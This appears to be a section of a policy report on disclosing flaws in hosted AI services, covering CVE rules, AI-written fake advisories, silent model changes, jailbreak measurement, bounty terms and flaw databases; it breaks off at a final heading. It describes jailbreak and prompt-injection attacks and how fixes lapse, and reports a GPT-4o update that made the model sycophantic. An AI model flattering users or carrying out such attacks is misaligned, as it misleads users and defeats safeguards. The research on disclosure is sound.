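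The reporter took the matter to MITRE, which first contacted the project on 10 February 2026. MITRE asked for the project's reasons again in May and June, and agreed on 24 June that the flaw should not get an ID. The dispute over one very minor flaw took more than four months, and the maintainers had to give nearly the same answer three times. A vendor could reasonably fear many such disputes if researchers requested IDs for every odd answer from a chatbot.

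Most of the work in Stenberg's argument comes from updating billions of copies. A flaw in a purely hosted service creates none of that work, because the provider has updated the only copy. Security teams still have to read the notice and decide whether it matters. If 10,000 teams spend five minutes each on a record, they spend about 830 hours in total, or roughly five months of one person's working time. That is very little time for a flaw that exposed the files of a million people, though it is a lot for a trivial one.

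Stenberg isn't arguing for silence about ordinary flaws either. *NVD damage continued* (2023) questions whether well-known open-source projects that never issue CVE IDs for flaws they rate low or medium are helping their users. The curl project's policy at the time was to register every problem that could affect security. It later made an exception for flaws that are practically impossible to exploit, which wouldn't cover a missing access check in a file search.

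### Invented vulnerabilities

Some of the advisories that security teams read describe flaws that don't exist. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published a batch of advisories, many of them for SQLite, a database built into a huge range of software. Several had CVE IDs and severity scores above 9. Researchers at the security company JFrog checked the account's 55 advisories and found that 54 were false and one described a real bug (Berger, 2026, *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*). JFrog believes that an AI model wrote the advisories.

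The researchers examined six of the SQLite reports. They downloaded the reported versions, read the code, and ran each reported attack on a copy built to detect memory errors. None of the attacks worked. Two reports described functions that did not yet exist in the reported version. Another cited line 3,555 of a file with only 2,706 lines.

The reports got through because MITRE's public form doesn't verify who is submitting, and nobody has to reproduce the flaw. Red Hat scored one of the invented flaws at 10, the maximum, and later lowered it to 7.6. Nair (2026) opened a ticket for another on a Red Hat tracker, and a maintainer closed it as "completely bogus" less than five hours later, but only after comparing the report with the code. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, noted that MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch on the day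 JFrog published its analysis.

Invented reports about a hosted assistant would be harder to disprove. JFrog could refute the SQLite reports because anyone can read SQLite's code and run old versions. Only the provider has the code of a hosted service, and its customers might not believe a denial. A CNA therefore has good reason to demand strong evidence before it publishes an outsider's claim about somebody else's service.

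A vendor that has confirmed a flaw in its own product has good reason to publish a record of it, even when customers have nothing to patch. Vendors have little to gain by inventing embarrassing flaws in their own products, so their records are among the most credible in the CVE list. Readers can also check outsiders' claims against them. JFrog noticed that invented SQLite flaws were missing from SQLite's own security page, which was informative only because SQLite's developers keep the page up to date.

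### Can users filter out the extra records?

A team that only patches machines can filter out these records with one rule that uses the exclusively-hosted-service tag. Many teams wouldn't need the rule, because a scanner that checks installed versions against affected ranges won't find a hosted service installed and so shouldn't raise an alert. Most of the remaining work falls on people who read the whole list or count its entries, and on users of tools that ignore the tag.

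However, the tag doesn't show whether customers need to act, so it isn't safe to delete every tagged record. Microsoft provides that information in a separate column, but a company that gets its data from the CVE list doesn't see it.

A safer approach is to let the patching team ignore tagged records, but send the ones about services the company uses to the staff who investigate intrusions or manage supplier contracts. This requires a list of those services, which many companies don't have. Staff can easily start using a service, such as Power Pages, without telling the people who keep the list. A standard field stating what customers need to do, if anything, with a short explanation, would help more than any filter based on where the product runs. The vendor already knows this when it writes the advisory, so filling in the field would take almost no work.

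### Vendors that publish more look less secure

Suppose ExampleCo discloses 12 flaws in its hosted service in a year and a competitor discloses none. The competitor may have a better product, or it may have fixed 30 flaws silently. A buyer who sees only the two totals will probably prefer the competitor. Both companies know this, so each has a reason to disclose less than the other.

CVE totals are especially bad evidence of security because they reflect how an organisation reports flaws as well as how many it has. Linux became a CNA in February 2024 and started assigning CVE IDs to thousands of bug fixes that its developers had copied into older versions, according to Epoch AI (2026). This policy sharply raised its count. The Stack reported that by 2025 the Linux kernel had more CVEs than any other product, ahead of Windows 10. It also pointed out that a high count can indicate a mature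 security programme that looks for flaws or pays people to find them.

Other evidence suggests that publishing habits affect CVE totals. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* examined the 100 organisations that publish the most CVEs and found that only 24 had measurably sped up their publishing in the previous 18 months. The rest had held steady, slowed down, or already been accelerating before then. All of them had access to AI tools for finding flaws, so staffing levels and the way they handled reports probably explain some of the differences. Empirical Security calls publication a human process, full of arguments about what deserves an ID.

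Even the overall CVE total is not a count of new flaws. VulnDB, a commercial database, includes every CVE, but it recorded 44,146 vulnerabilities for 2025, about 4,000 fewer than the number of CVEs that year. One reason, according to *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) on Brian Martin's blog, is that a CVE published in 2025 may describe a flaw disclosed in an earlier year. VulnDB also lists more than 116,000 vulnerabilities that have no CVE ID.

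A buyer could learn more from other measures, such as how long each flaw lasted, how quickly the vendor fixed it after a report, and whether the vendor's own staff found it. A vendor that finds most of its own flaws within days is probably doing better than one that learns about them from outsiders after a year. But these measures depend on dates and details that vendors often leave out, and they mean little for a vendor that publishes only when a researcher forces it to.

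No vendor can solve this problem alone, because the one that publishes the most flaws looks worst when buyers compare totals. A common rule would help, since buyers could then assume that a low count meant few flaws. But the penalty for openness does not seem prohibitive. Microsoft and Google Cloud both publish flaws in their hosted services, although no binding rule requires it. A small AI company might reasonably expect to suffer more, since those two are large and their customers would find it expensive to leave.

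### A severity threshold leaves the decision with the vendor

Microsoft and Google Cloud promise to publish critical flaws. This limits the number of notices while still telling customers about the most serious flaws. But the vendor assigns the rating, knowing that a critical rating leads to a public notice. When the facts support two ratings, staff may settle on the one that avoids a notice, even without any intent to deceive.

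The same facts often support more than one severity rating. When evaluators from the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General scored vulnerabilities independently, their CVSS scores were consistent only 12% of the time. NIST objected that its own analysts train for several months and that it double-checks every score, so trained staff may well agree more often. But EchoLeak scored 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NVD. A vendor that published only flaws with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more would have had to issue a notice under Microsoft's score but not under NVD's.

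A vendor can also misjudge a flaw it publishes. On 30 June 2026 Citrix disclosed CVE-2026-8452, a flaw in equipment that companies use to manage network traffic, and said it could make the equipment fail. In August the security company watchTowr showed that attackers could use it to run their own code without logging in. *Policy Pulse* estimates that defenders who trusted Citrix's description gave the flaw too low a priority for about eight weeks.

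Researchers could correct Citrix because the flaw was published and they could test the product. If a provider underrates a flaw in its own hosted service and therefore doesn't publish it, nobody else can disagree. The mistake then affects both whether the flaw becomes public and how urgently people treat it.

A threshold based on consequences would leave less room for judgement. For example, a provider could promise a notice whenever an outsider could have read or changed customers' data, or a flaw made customers' own records unreliable. That would cover ExampleCo's leak, which scored 6.5 out of 10, and the missing audit log entries, which Microsoft rated "important". The provider would still have to decide what an attacker could have done, but its engineers have to answer that factual question anyway to repair the flaw. This rule would produce more notices than a critical-only threshold,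 including some for leaks too small for most customers to care about.

### Telling only the affected customers

A private notice avoids several of these drawbacks. It doesn't lengthen the CVE list, add to the vendor's public total or give attackers a description of the flaw. It can also contain facts that no public document should, such as which of a customer's files a stranger opened. It is more useful than any advisory to a customer deciding whether to report a breach. If a provider's logs are complete and show that a flaw exposed 12 customers, writing to those 12 meets most of the need for notice.

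Private notices work less well when the provider can't tell whom the flaw affected. ExampleCo could use its logs to identify the accounts that strangers had reached in the last 30 days of its leak, but not in the first ten days. Notifying only those accounts would miss any victims from the first ten days. If ExampleCo instead wrote to everyone who had stored a file, the notice could go to a million people and would soon be public anyway, but there would be no official page for others to read and cite.

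The notice also has to reach the right person. It normally goes to whoever manages the account, who may have left the company or not recognise the notice's importance. The law firm's clients would hear about the leak only if the firm told them. Former customers may also have had files in the service during the exposure window, and a provider that uses its current mailing list will miss them.

Customers who receive private notices can't easily compare them. The CVE rules don't let a vendor assign an ID that it plans to keep private, so two customers might not know whether their notices concern the same flaw. Prospective customers also can't find out how many notices a provider has sent.

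A large customer can negotiate for better information, but a dentist's office that pays for the same assistant by credit card has no comparable power over the provider. The US government, for example, sets rules for its cloud providers through FedRAMP, its certification programme for cloud services. FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules on vulnerability response and reporting mandatory from June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028, but it now says that CISA's 2026 directive rules out such a slow schedule.

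A provider can write privately to the customers it believes were affected as soon as it has useful instructions for them, then publish an advisory once the repair has reached everyone. The private message can list the customer's files and keys, while the advisory gives the dates, the affected feature and a way for anyone the provider missed to ask whether the flaw affected them.

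## What do independent safety researchers lose when fixes go unrecorded?

Independent safety researchers test AI systems that they neither build nor control. When a provider fixes a hosted system and keeps no public record, they mainly lose the ability to interpret their own results. If an attack worked in March and fails in June, the provider may have repaired the flaw, or the March result may have been wrong. Researchers also lose public credit, warnings about similar systems, and reliable figures on which flaws are common.

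A CVE ID would solve only part of this problem, because most vendors and the CVE rules exclude jailbreaks, which safety researchers often study. A dated public note without an ID would help with jailbreaks too.

### How often hosted models change without notice

To reproduce an experiment, a second team has to run the same test on the same system. With a hosted model, the team can identify the system only by its name, and the provider can change the system without changing the name.

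An early study of this problem, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023, compared ChatGPT's behaviour over several months. But it is weak evidence of silent changes, because the versions it compared were publicly known to be different.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes to models whose names stayed the same. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some providers let customers see these probabilities. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each is one model served by one company) every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities for the start of each reply. The probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers flagged a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

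The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but other companies also host. None affected the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details.

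This method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. It would also miss many safety fixes. A filter that blocks only harmful requests leaves the answer to "x" unchanged, so the result for OpenAI doesn't show that the company made no such fixes. *You've Changed* (2025) describes another way to detect changes in a hosted model, but that method also can't show why an application built on the model has started behaving differently.

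Chatbot websites may be less stable than their APIs. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, repeatedly asked chatbots to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In late October and early November 2025, Grok's website gave ratings from 10 to 92, averaging 33. About a week later, it gave ratings between 70 and 75. Over the same period, the average from Grok's API stayed at 25. Elon Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts, but the researchers found no official documentation. Someone who had tested only the API would have missed the change that ordinary users saw.

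OpenAI has shown that a provider can document a change like this. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT excessively eager to please, and it began reversing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives both dates and explains what went wrong. A researcher who tested ChatGPT on 27 April can therefore tell that the results may come from an unusual version. The public account was useful even though this safety failure had no CVE ID. According to Willison (2025), the same model had received five major updates since its launch, so readers of a paper that names only "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" can't tell which version was tested.

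Experiments on hosted models fail to replicate mainly because researchers don't publish usable code and data, rather than because of silent changes. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI's models. Thirteen had incomplete or unusable code or data. The other five ran, but even with usable materials, only two seemed partly reproducible and none seemed fully reproducible.

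### An attack that stops working

Suppose a researcher writes 100 harmful requests and disguises each one the same way. In March a hosted assistant complies with 60 of them. In June the researcher sends the same 100 messages, and the assistant complies with 5.

Allowing for sampling error in both months, the success rate fell by roughly 44 to 66 percentage points. Luck can't explain the drop, because if the attack still worked 60% of the time and the trials were independent, the chance of five or fewer successes would be about 1 in 10^31.

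The numbers don't show what caused the fall. There are at least five possibilities:

- The provider trained the model to refuse these requests.
- It added a filter that recognises the disguise, perhaps only in the exact wording the researcher used.
- It replaced the model to save money, and the attack stopped working as a side effect.
- The researcher's test changed, for example because of a different system prompt or account.
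- The March figure was wrong.

The last possibility is common enough to take seriously. Researchers often use another AI model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can make mistakes. *JailMeter* (2026) describes a retest of 11 published attacks on 12 models. Newer models generally resisted the attacks better, which suggests real improvement. But some scoring methods count an attack as successful if the model seems willing to help, even when its answer is incoherent or off topic. Switching to a stricter judge would lower the measured success rate even if the assistant hadn't changed.

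The judge may also be a hosted model that changes without notice. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends recording the judge's version and repeating complete runs. If that evidence is missing, it recommends treating differences between success rates as merely descriptive.

A careful researcher can narrow down the causes without the provider's help:

| What to do in June | If about 60 succeed | If about 5 succeed |
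|---|---|---|
| Score the saved March replies with the June judge | The judge has not changed much, though it could have been wrong both times | The two judges disagree, so the assistant may not have changed |
| Repeat the attack on the March version of the model, if it is still available | The newer model probably resists the attack | A filter outside the model, or the test itself, probably changed |
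| Disguise the requests in different words | The provider may have blocked only the original wording | The change covers more than the original wording |

People should read samples of the replies as well, because two judges can share the same bias. Even if every check suggests a filter, the researcher won't know when the provider added it or whether it was a response to this attack.

Suppose the provider had published a short note saying that on 14 May it changed the input filter in all versions of the assistant to detect this disguise, and did not change the model. The researcher could then report that the attack worked 60% of the time before the fix and 5% some weeks after it. A second team that got 5% in June would know that its result didn't contradict the earlier 60%. Anyone comparing assistants could leave out measurements from before 14 May, or label them.

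The note would not prove that the filter caused the whole fall, since something else could have changed between March and June. Tests on 13 and 15 May would be much better evidence, but the researcher would have needed advance notice to run them, or would have had to test every day.

Two teams could report success rates of 60% and 5% for the same unchanged assistant and both be correct. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. One team might send each request once, while another sends it many times and counts a success if any attempt works. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, a team that allows 18 attempts will report a success rate of about 60% (1 − 0.95^18). A dated record of fixes wouldn't prevent this confusion, which is the researchers'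 responsibility to avoid.

GCG is an automated attack that adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its success rate on GPT models had fallen to about 5% by June 2024, after researchers released their collection of jailbreaks. The paper describes the drop as "likely due to safety patches". OpenAI could have said whether it patched the models, and when. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) could not reproduce some of the success rates in the original papers on the attacks it tested, and noted that differences in models and settings affect the results.

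### Was the fix complete, and did it last?

Even after an attack's success rate falls from 60% to 5%, an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent and the provider doesn't block the account, the attacker has slightly better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, and a 64% chance in 20. Whether the repair is good enough depends on what the attack can do and how many attempts the provider allows.

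Outsiders can't easily judge whether a fix worked without knowing what the provider meant to fix. If the provider meant to block one way of disguising a request, a request that gets through with a different disguise is a new finding. If it meant to stop all disguised requests of that kind, the same result shows that the repair was incomplete.

Bounty rules can leave researchers with no obvious place to report such remnants. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems, including some that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent, but only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. If the attack in the example had been a prompt injection, it would have qualified in March, when it worked 60% of the time, but not in June, when it worked 5% of the time. The rule probably spares OpenAI's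 staff many reports they couldn't confirm, but it also excludes attacks that work after a few dozen attempts.

A public record would also let people who had never heard of the attack test for it when a new model comes out. Datadog was still running its own tests, which is the only reason it noticed that Microsoft's fix to Copilot Studio had lapsed. If the researcher who found a flaw moves on to other work, perhaps nobody outside the vendor will check for it again.

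Scarso and colleagues found an ambiguous case in which a safeguard may have lapsed this way. On the web, Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs to rate the ethnonationalist claim. A later model, Opus 4.6, rated it 15 out of 100. The researchers regard the refusal as the better answer, and found no public documentation of the change. But 15 is a low rating, and Anthropic may never have intended the refusal as a safeguard. Without a record of what the company intended, outsiders can't tell a failed safeguard from a deliberate change.

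### Biased counts of flaws

Researchers may want to know which flaws are becoming more common or whether a new training method has made models safer. Public counts of flaws are a poor guide because they include only those that someone could report and someone chose to publish.

Piao and colleagues found that 8% of companies providing AI models offered no way to report vulnerabilities, compared with 68% of companies selling data science and machine learning platforms. A database built from outsiders' reports would therefore probably undercount flaws in those platforms. Bounties may also skew the counts, because researchers have a reason to look where rewards are higher. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, nine paid more for them than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

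The bias by type of flaw can be even stronger. Suppose a provider fixes 40 missing access checks and 40 jailbreaks in a year, but publishes half of the access fixes and none of the jailbreak fixes. A researcher who counts the public records will find 20 access flaws and no jailbreaks, which could look like evidence that the provider's safety training works perfectly.

Providers also hold information that could help estimate how many flaws remain unfound. If two teams independently find 20 and 15 flaws, and five are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5, or 60. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first. A provider can make this estimate from its duplicate reports, but outsiders normally can't because they don't see those reports. For outsiders to make it, the provider would have to publish how many people reported each flaw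 as well as which flaws it fixed.

### Credit for the finder

A public advisory can establish who found a flaw and when. This matters to researchers who need evidence of their work for a job, a grant or an academic promotion.

OpenAI offers to credit finders who ask, either in an advisory, in release notes or on its page of CVE IDs. It generally doesn't assign IDs to flaws on its servers, so it has nowhere to credit the finder of such a flaw unless it publishes something else about it. Anthropic pays a bounty only to the first person to send a reproducible report. If it closes a report as a duplicate, the researcher gets no bounty and may have no way to check the decision.

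Researchers can partly protect themselves by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of their report, a short code calculated from the text. If they later release the report, anyone can confirm that it existed when they published the fingerprint. But the fingerprint can't show that the flaw was real or that the provider fixed it, and only the provider can confirm both with authority.

### Warning other developers

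Many attacks work on more than one company's model. A fix at one company protects only its own users, and its competitors may not learn that they have the same flaw.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. It found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Researchers who wanted to warn everyone had to fill in many separate forms, which used different categories and ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Someone who has found a flaw in five assistants may reasonably give up after reporting it to one or two companies.

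Publishing a finding doesn't guarantee that the right people will notice it. By July 2025 Tenable was ready to publish its finding that a link could make ChatGPT run an attacker's prompt. Varonis later reported CoSnitch, a very similar weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Personal. A public notice lets other developers check their products, but it works much better if somebody sends it to them.

### A standard flaw report and a coordination centre

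*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes remedies for several of these problems: standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone who might need them. The proposals cover safety failures as well as security vulnerabilities, so a jailbreak or a biased answer could qualify even if it could never receive a CVE ID.

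*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how a coordination centre could use tags to route reports. For example, Meta might subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency to those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. The finder would send one report, and the tags would determine who received it.

FLARE-AI, released in June 2026, is a working version of part of this plan. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and built an online form that works as follows:

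1. The researcher answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the form stops and directs the researcher to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
2. The form uses the other answers to choose which questions to ask next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a researcher can fill in up to 30.
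3. The researcher identifies the affected systems. Developers told the team that they need the model, its version and how the person reached it, such as through a website or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name.
4. The form produces a report that software can read. The researcher can keep it private or send it to a selection of developers, government agencies and flaw databases.

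Several organisations have committed to receiving reports this way. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

FLARE-AI mainly helps warn other developers. It would do less for the researcher whose attack stopped working, because the form describes a flaw when someone finds it, and only the provider knows when and how it made the repair. FLARE-AI also keeps no central store of reports, which protects sensitive ones from theft but leaves no shared history to search. A database or the provider therefore has to publish the outcome of each report.

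### Legal protection since 2024

Researchers who test a hosted model usually need an account, which the provider can close. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* explains that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much independent safety research, leaving researchers at risk of a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research done in good faith.

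Some companies now make such promises. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67% of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of the others. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced standard wording for AI research. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support the researcher if someone else sues. The announcement did not list any company that had adopted it.

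*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that a safe harbour should also protect researchers from losing their accounts for legitimate testing. For a researcher who tests the same assistant every month, losing the account may be a more immediate danger than a lawsuit. Companies could offer this protection by contract without waiting for a new law. A safe harbour makes research less risky but doesn't require providers to announce their fixes.

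### Can researchers simply publish their own findings?

Researchers can often publish their own accounts of the flaws they find, and most of what outsiders know about silent fixes comes from researchers who did. A company that doesn't want to write an advisory might therefore argue that the researcher can publish the details instead.

Bounty terms restrict what researchers can publish and when. Anthropic requires them to get its permission before disclosing even that a flaw exists, and sets no deadline for giving it. OpenAI asks researchers to keep a flaw secret while it works on a fix, then agrees a disclosure timetable with them, also with no fixed limit. A short delay protects users, but without an end date, researchers can't be sure of publishing before the model is withdrawn.

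Anthropic also tells researchers not to "retain any data" they collect. The clause is probably meant to protect customers' information, but read literally, it could cover the assistant's replies. Researchers need to keep those replies to rescore an old experiment or prove that a repaired flaw was real. An exception for replies that contain nobody else's data would fix this.

Anthropic's terms are generous in letting researchers report similar flaws to other companies, and Anthropic promises never to restrict such reports. A researcher waiting for permission to publish can still warn a competitor whose product has the same weakness.

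Some research happens in programmes that outsiders can't examine. Piao and colleagues found ten vendors with private bounty programmes whose scope only invited researchers could see. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks, and researchers have to apply to join them.

A researcher can decline a bounty and publish independently, but loses the payment and perhaps the legal protection. Even then, the researcher can't say when the flaw was repaired, what caused it or which systems the repair covered. Nobody outside the provider can publish the flaws that its own staff found.

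### Do model snapshots solve the problem?

A dated snapshot of a model is supposed to stay the same when newer versions come out. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a snapshot's outputs. Angermeir and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown how well this promise holds. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes on OpenAI's endpoints, which is some evidence that the promise holds, although their test would miss a filter that reacts only to harmful requests.

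In the March and June example, a snapshot would let the researcher run the old model again. But it preserves only the model, so the provider may still change the filters around it, and the public website may use a different version or system prompt.

Providers also withdraw model snapshots. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to do so within two years. About a third of the 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), the provider withdrew four of the eight model variants in the main comparison a month after the researchers had tested them.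 At least one of the four, a version of Google's Gemma 3, is an open-weight model that another team could run on its own machines, but this isn't possible with a closed model.

Providers also have a safety reason to retire old snapshots, which may contain flaws they have fixed in newer ones. A provider could limit access to old snapshots to approved researchers, which would protect ordinary users but exclude other researchers. A dated record of fixes costs much less to keep than a working copy of every old model, and it remains useful after the models are retired.

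### Could the records help attackers?

The best argument against detailed public records of safety failures is that they could help attackers. A jailbreak may keep working after the fix, on a competitor's model or on the same model with a few words changed, unlike an attack that relied on a missing access check. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaw reports in one place could attract attackers looking for unfixed flaws.

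A public record can help other researchers interpret their results without including the exact prompt or the harmful answer. For example, it could list the type of attack (a disguised request), the name of the assistant it worked on, the date the provider changed the input filter (14 May), and the drop in the attack's success rate in a stated test (from 60% to 5%). Publishing the remaining 5% might encourage some attackers to persist, so a provider could reasonably withhold that figure until it had improved the fix.

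Researchers can't reproduce an experiment from a record that omits the prompt. The provider, or a body that researchers trust, could share the prompt with approved teams under rules against passing it on. The MLCommons team already keeps detailed internal records of each attack's origin, settings, code and test results. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, even describing how the request was disguised might help an attacker, so the public record might have to give only the date of the fix and the affected system. Researchers could still use that date to determine whether a measurement was taken before or after the fix.

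## Could other databases or legal duties do the job?

Other databases can publicly list flaws that have no CVE ID, and some also accept jailbreaks and biased answers. These databases depend on someone disclosing the flaw, so they miss flaws that a provider finds and fixes silently. New laws require companies to report some undisclosed problems, but most of these duties begin only after an attack or serious harm, and the reports go to government agencies.

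### Six other places to list a flaw

Wiz's *The Open Cloud Vulnerability & Security Issue Database* (2022) collects publicly known flaws in cloud services. The AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor record harm and near-harm from AI. The non-profit AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) catalogues ways that AI models fail. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the European Vulnerability Database. GCVE, which CIRCL started in Luxembourg, lets many organisations assign identifiers to flaws independently.

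| Database | Who may file? | Can the vendor block an entry? | Do safety failures fit? | Likely readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Cloud database | Anyone; maintainers review | No veto in its guidelines | Only if they are also security issues | Cloud security teams |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone; editors review | No veto | Yes, if they caused or nearly caused harm | Researchers, journalists, policymakers |
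| OECD monitor | It gathers news articles itself | No veto | Yes, if the news covers them | Governments, researchers |
| AVID | Anyone; editors review | No veto | Yes | AI developers and researchers |
| European Vulnerability Database | Anyone can notify ENISA of a flaw in a covered product | Yes, for entries that start as reports under the Cyber Resilience Act | Only if they are also vulnerabilities | European security teams and agencies |
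| GCVE | Any member authority | Probably not, since another authority can list the flaw | Each authority decides, but the formats suit vulnerabilities | Security teams and toolmakers |

Wiz's database grew out of a list Piper kept and is close to what Piper and other campaigners wanted in 2022. Contributors fill in a form or edit the project's files, and must supply public references, a severity estimate and credit for the finder. The database is also meant to list the exact steps customers can take to detect or prevent each problem, which Microsoft's record for Azure Monitor lacked. Amitai Cohen of Wiz told TechTarget that the same issue had sometimes appeared in different providers' services and that this deserved further investigation.

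Google, itself a cloud provider, agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz. Wiz's list of cloud providers' mistakes now has an owner with a potential conflict of interest, although the list's open licence lets anyone copy the data and continue it elsewhere.

### How two incident databases recorded the audit log flaw

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both list the flaw that left gaps in Copilot's audit log, although Microsoft refused to give it a CVE ID. The AI Incident Database entry has a single source, Korman's article for Pistachio, so it lacks facts that Korman also lacked, such as when the gaps began.

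The OECD's entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), draws on six news articles from 20 and 21 August 2025, two of which have the same headline. As with SearchLeak, the AI-written entry labels the flaw an "AI incident" although it describes no specific harm. Anyone who counted these labels would include a harm that nobody has demonstrated. A vulnerability database avoids this problem because an entry requires only evidence that someone could exploit the flaw.

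Incident databases record events, so ExampleCo's 40-day leak would fit poorly if nobody had opened the exposed files. AVID records the failures themselves and sorts them under security, ethics and performance, so it can include data leaks, biased answers and unreliable ones. An early entry covers gender bias in how Google's language model BERT completes sentences. Of the six, AVID is best suited to the jailbreaks and harmful answers that CVE usually excludes.

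Few security teams would see an entry in AVID or an incident database, because their scanners and data feeds mostly rely on CVE IDs. The entry would mainly reach people who go looking for it. The standard flaw report that Longpre and colleagues propose would make it easier to file in several places, but it wouldn't change which lists companies check.

### Europe's two numbering systems

On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE Board that its government contract to run the CVE program would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last minute, but the scare made security teams worry about depending on a single American funder and encouraged rivals. CIRCL announced GCVE in April, and ENISA launched its database in May, although EU law had already required one.

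The European Vulnerability Database gives flaws its own numbers but also imports CVE Records, so it includes the hosted flaws that Microsoft and Google publish. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), also requires ENISA to add publicly known flaws that companies or researchers have reported under the Act, once a fix exists. But ENISA must do so "in agreement with the manufacturer", so a company that wanted no entry could presumably withhold its agreement.

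ENISA is also a Root in the CVE program, and *Policy Pulse* reported that the company VulNow became a CNA under it on 1 July 2026. A European researcher may therefore get a CVE ID through a European organisation, under the same CVE rules.

GCVE is more independent because each member authority has its own number and can assign IDs without asking a central body. CVE IDs have the authority number 0, so EchoLeak appears in GCVE's database as GCVE-0-2025-32711. According to GCVE (2026), seven authorities joined between June and August 2026, including the Linux company SUSE and the Exim email software project.

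Two GCVE projects could help with the gaps in records for hosted services:

- A draft standard would let people propose additions to an existing CVE Record, under a matching number but separate from the vendor's text. A researcher who knew when the Azure Monitor flaw first appeared could add the date that Microsoft left out. The standard was still under discussion in August.
- A format published on 31 July lets named observers record what they saw and when, including whether a patch worked. Datadog could have used it to record that Microsoft's repair to Copilot Studio was working in October 2025 and had partly lapsed by November.

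Because GCVE has so many authorities, two of them may number the same flaw separately or publish conflicting accounts of it. GCVE treats reports of exploitation and patching as claims by a particular source, so readers have to decide which source to believe. A specialist can reasonably be expected to do this, but it is harder for a small company that just wants to know whether its files were safe.

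### Committing to a record before publishing it

A vendor that fears helping attackers could fix the wording of a record now and publish it later. Anthropic does this for flaws that its Claude models find in other people's open-source software. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Each entry is a hash commitment, the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint that a researcher can use to prove when a report existed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the method:

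1. Anthropic writes the details of a flaw in a file with a fixed layout. The file includes the affected project, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings.
2. It runs the file through a public formula called SHA-3-512, which turns text of any length into a code of 128 characters. The same text always produces the same code, while changing one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the code, or to find another text that produces it.
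3. It publishes the code and a date. Readers can see that a record exists but can't tell which project it concerns.
4. After reporting the flaw to the project's maintainers, it adds the discovery date and the severity ratings.
5. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the file. Anyone can run the file through the same formula and check that the result matches the earlier code.

A hash can't make anyone publish the text on time. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still hidden in June 2026 after passing Anthropic's 90-day limit. He also found that the ledger linked only 14 of its 27 revealed flaws to a CVE ID, though all 27 had one. One well-known flaw, CVE-2026-4747, was missing from the ledger, but Anthropic had added it by November.

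### What a ledger of hosted fixes would prove

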